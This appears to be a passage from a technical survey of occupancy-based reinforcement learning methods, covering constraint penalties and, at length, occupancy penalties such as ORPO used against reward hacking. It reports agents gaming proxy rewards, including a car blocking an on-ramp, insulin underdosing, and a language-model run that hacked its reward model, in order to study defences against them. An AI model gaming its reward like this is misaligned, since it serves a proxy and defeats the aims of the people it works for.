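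The constants are large. For a model with 100 parameters and a total error of 0.1, the bound requires roughly 95 million samples at 95% confidence, even if its other constants are 1. An error of 0.1 could also mean that the estimate for a single state is off by 0.05, which would be useless for enforcing a 1% limit on time in a hazardous place. If the model cannot represent the true occupancy, some error remains however much data the agent collects.

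If the objective is concave and the policy satisfies the strong condition, the whole method needs on the order of $k/\varepsilon^4$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

In the experiments, several agents on a 10-by-10 grid had to reach separate goals with the help of demonstrations. Counting did relatively well with 100 joint states, but the learned model was clearly better with 1,000 and 10,000. It also beat counting on a continuous navigation task, where counting required dividing the space into cells. A StarCraft combat task was too large for counting, so it had no baseline. These were all imitation problems, so the results support using the method to penalize distance from a trusted policy, but the experiments did not test whether it can keep an agent within a safety limit.

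If known features describe how the environment moves, the estimation problem can be much smaller. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* assumes that

$$P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s')$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are known lists of features and $M$ is an unknown matrix. Averaging both sides over the agent's current behaviour shows that the next step's occupancy is the average of $\phi$ multiplied by $M\psi(s')$. With 50 features, the agent can estimate 50 averages and the matrix instead of a separate share for each of a million states. Thanks to its exploration bonus, the method also does not need a starting distribution that covers every state.

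### Limits as penalties

A gradient method can also enforce a limit by charging for violations. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* subtracts $\beta$ times the squared violation and takes gradient steps on the result. If the two-zone robot earns 1 per step in B and has a cap of $1/4$, its objective is $m-\beta(m-\tfrac14)^2$ above the cap, and the optimum is

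$$m = \frac14 + \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

The designer needs $\beta=50$ to get within 0.01 of the cap. A larger $\beta$ makes the objective more sharply curved, so the steps have to be smaller.

The method estimates the occupancy once per batch and uses the same runs for the gradient. Its analysis bounds the resulting bias instead of removing it, which requires very large batches. Reducing both the loss and the violation to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ runs, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. However, the guarantee covers the last policy and does not require a policy strictly within the limit.

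The experiments went better than this bound suggests. The agent had to spread its time as evenly as possible while obeying a safety limit. Late in training on a grid, 92% of its saved policies exceeded the limit by at most 0.01, compared with 51% for a method that learned a multiplier. On a pole-balancing task with continuous states, which the theory does not cover, the figures were 94% and 53%. Once $\beta$ was large enough, its exact value mattered little, except that training on the grid took about 10,000 epochs to converge with $\beta = 100$ and 3,500 with $\beta = 0.1$.

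A multiplier $\lambda$ can remove the remaining violation without a large $\beta$. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines it with the squared penalty. The resulting penalty for each step in B would be $\lambda+\beta(m-\tfrac14)$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\beta=4$, and the robot finds the best policy in each round. Its share of time in B is then 0.50, 0.375 and 0.3125 in the first three rounds, and the excess over the cap continues to halve each round.

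Because of the squared term, each round needs a policy-gradient method instead of Q-learning. For the tabular case, Lu and colleagues prove that after a number of gradient evaluations on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$, the last policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and violates each limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

### When the penalty is uncertain or not concave

A designer may not know exactly how heavy the penalty should be. Suppose the robot's penalty is $\kappa m^2$ and $\kappa$ could be anything from 1 to 3. A cautious designer assumes $\kappa=3$, which gives $m=1/6$. If $\kappa$ turns out to be 2, the robot scores 0.111 instead of the best possible 0.125, a small loss in exchange for protection against a heavier penalty.

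*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy against the worst penalty in a given set. It alternates between gradient steps that make the penalty worse and steps that improve the policy. The policy is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where no small change of parameters helps to first order. If the objective is strongly concave in the uncertain quantities, the squared gradient shrinks on average as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds. The method has a global guarantee only for small problems with a known model, where the designer can optimise the occupancy directly.

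One test involved fine-tuning a 70-million-parameter language model to be helpful while limiting a safety cost. Training converged, but the objective was linear in the occupancy, so this did not test nonlinear penalties.

The chain rule still gives the correct gradient when $F$ is not concave in the occupancy, as with the per-step variance penalty, but a stationary point may then be a poor policy. Barakat and colleagues prove that their method brings the average squared gradient below $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but this bound does not guarantee anything about how good the resulting policy is.

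For the robot with the earlier variance penalty, gradient ascent has the same weakness as Frank–Wolfe because it ends in A or B depending on which side of $m=1/4$ it starts. The designer can run it from several starting policies and keep the highest-scoring result, but that result isn't guaranteed to be the best policy.

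## Do occupancy penalties work with neural networks and against reward hacking?

Policy gradients let a designer apply an occupancy penalty to a neural network, at least approximately. The most direct tests of whether this makes an agent safer come from work on reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the reward its designer wrote but badly on what the designer wanted. In one traffic simulator, the written reward is the average speed of all cars. A self-driving car can raise this average by stopping on an on-ramp, which keeps the highway clear while the cars behind it wait forever.

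In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising distance from the occupancy of a trusted base policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.

### What counts as hacking?

The written reward is a proxy for a true reward that the agent never sees. Designers tend to choose proxies that track the true reward in familiar situations. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds do go with shorter journeys. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy, $R$ the true reward and $\bar d$ the occupancy of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy *r-correlated* if

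$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar d}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde J_0}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J_0}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

where $\tilde J_0$ and $J_0$ are the base policy's average rewards, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards across its steps. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong where the base policy never goes. It also covers rewards learned from data. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9. However, the definition is weak when the base policy is poor, because an agent that games its proxy but still outperforms that policy does not count as reward hacking.

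### How much true reward does the penalty protect?

The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(d\,\|\,\bar d) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d(s,a)-\bar d(s,a)\big)^2}{\bar d(s,a)}$$

If the two-zone robot's base policy spends 10% of its time in B, then, counting states only, a policy that spends 25% of its time there has a divergence of 0.25, and one that never leaves B has a divergence of 9.

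Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in units of $\tilde\sigma$, and $G$ its gain in true reward, in units of $\sigma$. For any policy that goes only where the base policy sometimes goes, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

To prove the bound, we standardise both rewards and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\bar d$ to $d$ raises the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder's average rises by $g - rG$, so $g - rG$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which rearranges to the bound. If $r=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, a policy is certain to beat the base policy on the true reward once its proxy gain exceeds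 0.6 standard deviations.

The designer therefore maximises the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This guards against hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards without visiting any state that the reference policy never visits, yet the bound is never positive. Like the KL divergence, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that does visit such states.

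Because of the square root, moving twice as far from the base policy's occupancy in the same direction doubles both the proxy gain and the penalty. A direction that is worth taking at all is therefore worth taking as far as possible. Suppose the robot's proxy reward is 1 per step in B and the penalty is $\lambda|m-0.1|/0.3$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.3, the robot keeps to the base policy's 10%, and if $\lambda$ is below 0.3, it stays in B permanently. No weight makes a share of 25% the unique optimum. Without the square root, a weight of 0.3 on $\chi^2$ gives exactly 25%.

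### Why not penalise the action probabilities?

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the KL divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the base policy's. This is much easier to compute than an occupancy penalty, but as with the robot that rarely changed zones, small changes in actions can add up to large changes in the states reached. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in a simulator of diabetes patients that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy reward penalises insulin use. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

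They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities can rule out hacking in general. In their construction, the agent can move permanently from a good state to a bad one, and the proxy reward is wrongly higher in the bad state. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, if the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step, a policy that leaves with probability 2% has a KL divergence from it of only 0.004 in that state, but spends a third less of its time there. For any standard divergence between action probabilities, and any increasing function of it, some version of this problem still rewards the agent for hacking.

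Chatbot training is an exception because developers usually treat a whole response as a single action. The prompt doesn't depend on the policy, so action and occupancy divergences are the same. They generally differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the agent's actions affect what it sees next.

### How ORPO estimates the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It repeats five steps:

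1. Run the current policy and the base policy.
2. Train a neural network, the discriminator, to tell which policy produced each step.
3. Use its outputs to estimate the ratio of the two occupancies and the divergence $\chi^2$.
4. Subtract the resulting penalty from the proxy reward at each step.
5. Improve the policy on this adjusted reward with PPO.

If $u(s,a)$ is the discriminator's output, it minimises

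$$\mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\log(1+e^{-u})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\bar d}\big[\log(1+e^{u})\big]$$

The best possible output is $\log(d/\bar d)$. If a certain step is three times as common under the current policy, the ideal output is $\log 3$, and $e^u$ recovers the ratio. The average of $e^u-1$ over the current policy's steps estimates $\chi^2$. Unlike the maximum-likelihood methods described earlier, ORPO never needs a model of either occupancy on its own. The adjusted reward is

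$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{u(s,a)}$$

This is the true gradient reward, because the derivative of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with respect to $d(s,a)$ is $d/(\bar d\sqrt{\chi^2})$. Writing $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as a sum over visits instead gives the frozen penalty, which is $(d/\bar d-1)/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ per visit. The two differ by the same amount in every state, so they lead to the same best responses if all episodes have the same length. If the agent can end an episode early, an extra penalty at every step gives it a reason to do so. The same kind of difference appears in ORPO, whose derivation uses $e^u$ while its pseudocode uses $e^u-1$.

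Without the square root, it would matter whether the penalty was the gradient of $\chi^2$ or the frozen value. The gradient is $2d/\bar d$ and the frozen penalty is $d/\bar d-1$, so freezing halves the coefficient of $d/\bar d$. For the robot, a weight of 0.3 makes 25% optimal, but with the frozen penalty the fixed point is at 40%. The KL version of ORPO doesn't have this problem because its penalty is logarithmic.

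### What makes training unstable?

ORPO trains a policy, a discriminator and a critic together, and each affects what the others should learn. If the discriminator lags, the agent is penalised for its old behaviour instead of its current one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by training the discriminator after the policy in each round. In a pandemic simulator, the true reward fell from −10.68 to −11.51 and varied more between runs. In three other environments, the change made little difference.

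*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) argues that ORPO's original discriminator was undertrained. In the traffic simulator, its loss stayed near 1.4, the same as for a network that always answers "equally likely". With many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2. Neither number is conclusive. No discriminator can tell two identical policies apart, so a loss that stays near 1.4 might just mean that the policies were similar. A loss of 0.2 would mean that they almost never produced the same kind of step, which is odd when one policy is penalised for moving away from the other, so the network may have partly memorised its training batch. Better evidence is that training the discriminator longer greatly reduced the time ORPO's agent spent in places the base policy never visited.

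Liu and colleagues also prove that, apart from a fixed approximation error, the average error in the estimated ratio shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Even a small average error is compatible with a serious mistake. Suppose the base policy spends 0.001% of its time in some region and the agent spends 1% there. A discriminator that misses this region completely adds only 0.01 to the average error, but the region contributes about 10 to $\chi^2$.

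The adjusted reward also changes during training. It contains $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a change in one part of the agent's behaviour alters the per-step penalty everywhere. Near the base policy, the penalty (after subtracting the constant) is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so small errors change it a lot. Training starts near the base policy in the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, where ORPO initialises the agent with that policy. Far from the base policy, the exponential magnifies any error in the discriminator's output. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating $\chi^2$. Without clipping, training failed with numerical errors. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect. But clipping also limits the penalty in places the base policy never visits, where it should be infinite,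 so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

The critic probably adds a further delay, because it learned its value estimates under earlier versions of the discriminator. ORPO collects fresh runs in every round, which should limit the problem.

### Five tests of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, with five random seeds per setting:

- **Traffic:** the proxy is average speed, and the true reward favours short commutes.
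- **Pandemic:** the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits some political costs.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin, and the proxy prioritises saving money over the patient's health.
- **Language model:** a model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- **Gridworld:** a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

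The table gives the median true reward for the best penalty weight tested. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
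| Action penalty, $\chi^2$ | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, $\chi^2$ | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, $\chi^2$ | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked its proxy reward in every environment. In the traffic and glucose environments, the best occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it closed about 20%. In the gridworld, the agent with the best occupancy penalty did better than the agent trained on the true reward, so the latter must not have learned an optimal policy.

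Occupancy penalties clearly beat action penalties in the pandemic, glucose and gridworld environments. The difference was small in traffic, where the state-only $\chi^2$ penalty did worse than either action penalty. The choice between $\chi^2$ and KL mattered less than the choice between occupancy and action penalties. KL had the best median in the pandemic simulator, while $\chi^2$ was well ahead in the gridworld.

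The language-model test compares only the two divergences, since occupancy and action penalties are equivalent there. An AI judge preferred the $\chi^2$-trained model's answers to the base model's in 52% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the seed. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs hacked the reward. The results probably differ because the $\chi^2$ penalty grows with the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. For a response that training has made 100 times as likely, the penalties are roughly 100 and 4.6. These models are very small by 2026 standards, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

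The table overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. The choice can matter a great deal. In traffic, the best weight for state-action $\chi^2$ gave −1.15. At half that weight, the median was −1.35 but some runs hacked the proxy, and at a quarter, the median was −54. We would expect a sudden collapse like this from the square root. More encouragingly for designers, the full results show that the best $\chi^2$ weight was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation in all four environments with occupancy penalties. The theorem would give such a low weight only for a correlation of about 0.98.

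Training can fall well short of the theory. If the penalty weight equals the proxy's full standard deviation, the bound covers any positively correlated proxy, so a policy whose penalised score at least matches the base policy's can't have a lower true reward. But in the glucose simulator, state-action $\chi^2$ at this weight gave a median score of −113, well below the base policy's −73. Either the optimiser or the discriminator failed, or the reported score weighted time differently from the discounted theory.

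### Training against the worst reward

ORPO maximises a lower bound that isn't as tight as it could be. Liu and colleagues instead consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and maximise the return under the worst of them. This max-min problem has a closed form. In the same standardised units, the worst-case gain is

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

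The change in the agent's behaviour has one component in the direction of the proxy reward, which contributes $g^2$ to the divergence, and another unrelated to the proxy, which contributes the rest. An adversary that must keep the correlation fixed can reduce the true gain only through the unrelated component, so the method penalizes only that component. With $r=0.8$, $g=1$ and $\chi^2=1.25$, ORPO's bound guarantees a true gain of 0.41 standard deviations, and the max-min formula guarantees 0.50.

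A little algebra shows that, for a given $r$, both formulas are positive for exactly the same policies. The max-min method therefore proves the same policies safe, but it gives them a larger guarantee and ranks policies differently. It also has ORPO's all-or-nothing property, because $g$ and both square roots double when the agent moves twice as far.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary chooses the weights, so a designer can see from them which features a policy is most likely to exploit. This variant did best when the assumption was right and did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

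Liu and colleagues tested their methods in the same five environments. Both methods achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO while staying competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the team also scored each policy on 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

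These comparisons favour the max-min method somewhat, because it optimises worst-case return. The evaluation also excluded runs that entered places the base policy never visited, although hacking is most likely there. Time spent in those places was reported separately. Part of the improvement came from the discriminator alone, since ORPO's worst-case returns rose when Liu and colleagues trained its discriminator for longer.

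The designer still has to choose $r$. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of $r$ and, without using the true reward, selected the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. The selected values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge there is no principled way to find the best value.

### Can any penalty weight pick out the intended policy?

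A more basic objection is that the penalty may suppress good behaviour along with hacking. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe policy in a version where hacking was impossible, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They then used 1,000 runs to estimate each policy's observed return $J$ and its divergence $D$ from the safe policy.

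For the penalised objective to rank the intended policy first, its weight has to satisfy two conditions. If the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the intended one is, these are

$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{intended}}}{D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{intended}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{intended}}-J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{intended}}}$$

If the penalty weight is below this range, the hacking policy scores higher than the intended one, and if it is above the range, the safe policy does. No weight makes the intended policy score highest if the hacking policy is closer to the safe policy than the intended one is and also has a higher observed return.

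The table shows the percentage of the ten seeds that had a suitable weight. Opryshko and colleagues made the policies random by either applying a softmax to the Q-values or replacing 5% of greedy choices with random ones.

| Policies and penalty | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
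| 5% random, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No one trained an agent with a penalty in this test, so the failures come from the objective, not from a poor discriminator or an unstable critic. If no penalty weight makes the intended policy score highest of the three, even a perfect optimiser would return a different policy. Passing the test doesn't guarantee success, because a fourth policy might score higher than all three.

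The two-zone robot can fail the same test. Suppose the safe policy spends 10% of its time in B, the intended policy 25% and the hacking policy 100%, with a proxy reward of 1 per step in B. With the penalty $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, no weight works, because it would have to be both above and below 0.3. With plain $\chi^2$, any weight between about 0.09 and 0.6 works, and with KL, any weight between about 0.34 and 1.6. The square root is one possible cause of failure, but it can't be the only one in the gridworlds, where KL usually did no better.

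ORPO's theory partly answers the objection, because it guarantees only that the learned policy is no worse than the base policy. An optimiser that can't reach the intended policy may still find one that improves on the safe policy without hacking, and a test with three fixed policies can't detect this. The result also depends on the base policy. ORPO did very well in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato gridworld, but its base policy was trained on the true reward and then given 10% random actions, so it was already close to the intended behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues' safe policy came from a version of the world without the hack, and some of the policies they trained on the true reward behaved quite differently from it. An occupancy penalty is better suited to refining a policy that is already nearly right than to discovering a very different one.

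Opryshko and colleagues' own method doesn't use penalties. When a new experience has a surprising reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data without hacking, and training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It also can't reject a hack that already scores well under the agent's reward estimate. Opryshko and colleagues didn't train ORPO on these tasks, so the results don't show how much true reward it would have achieved.
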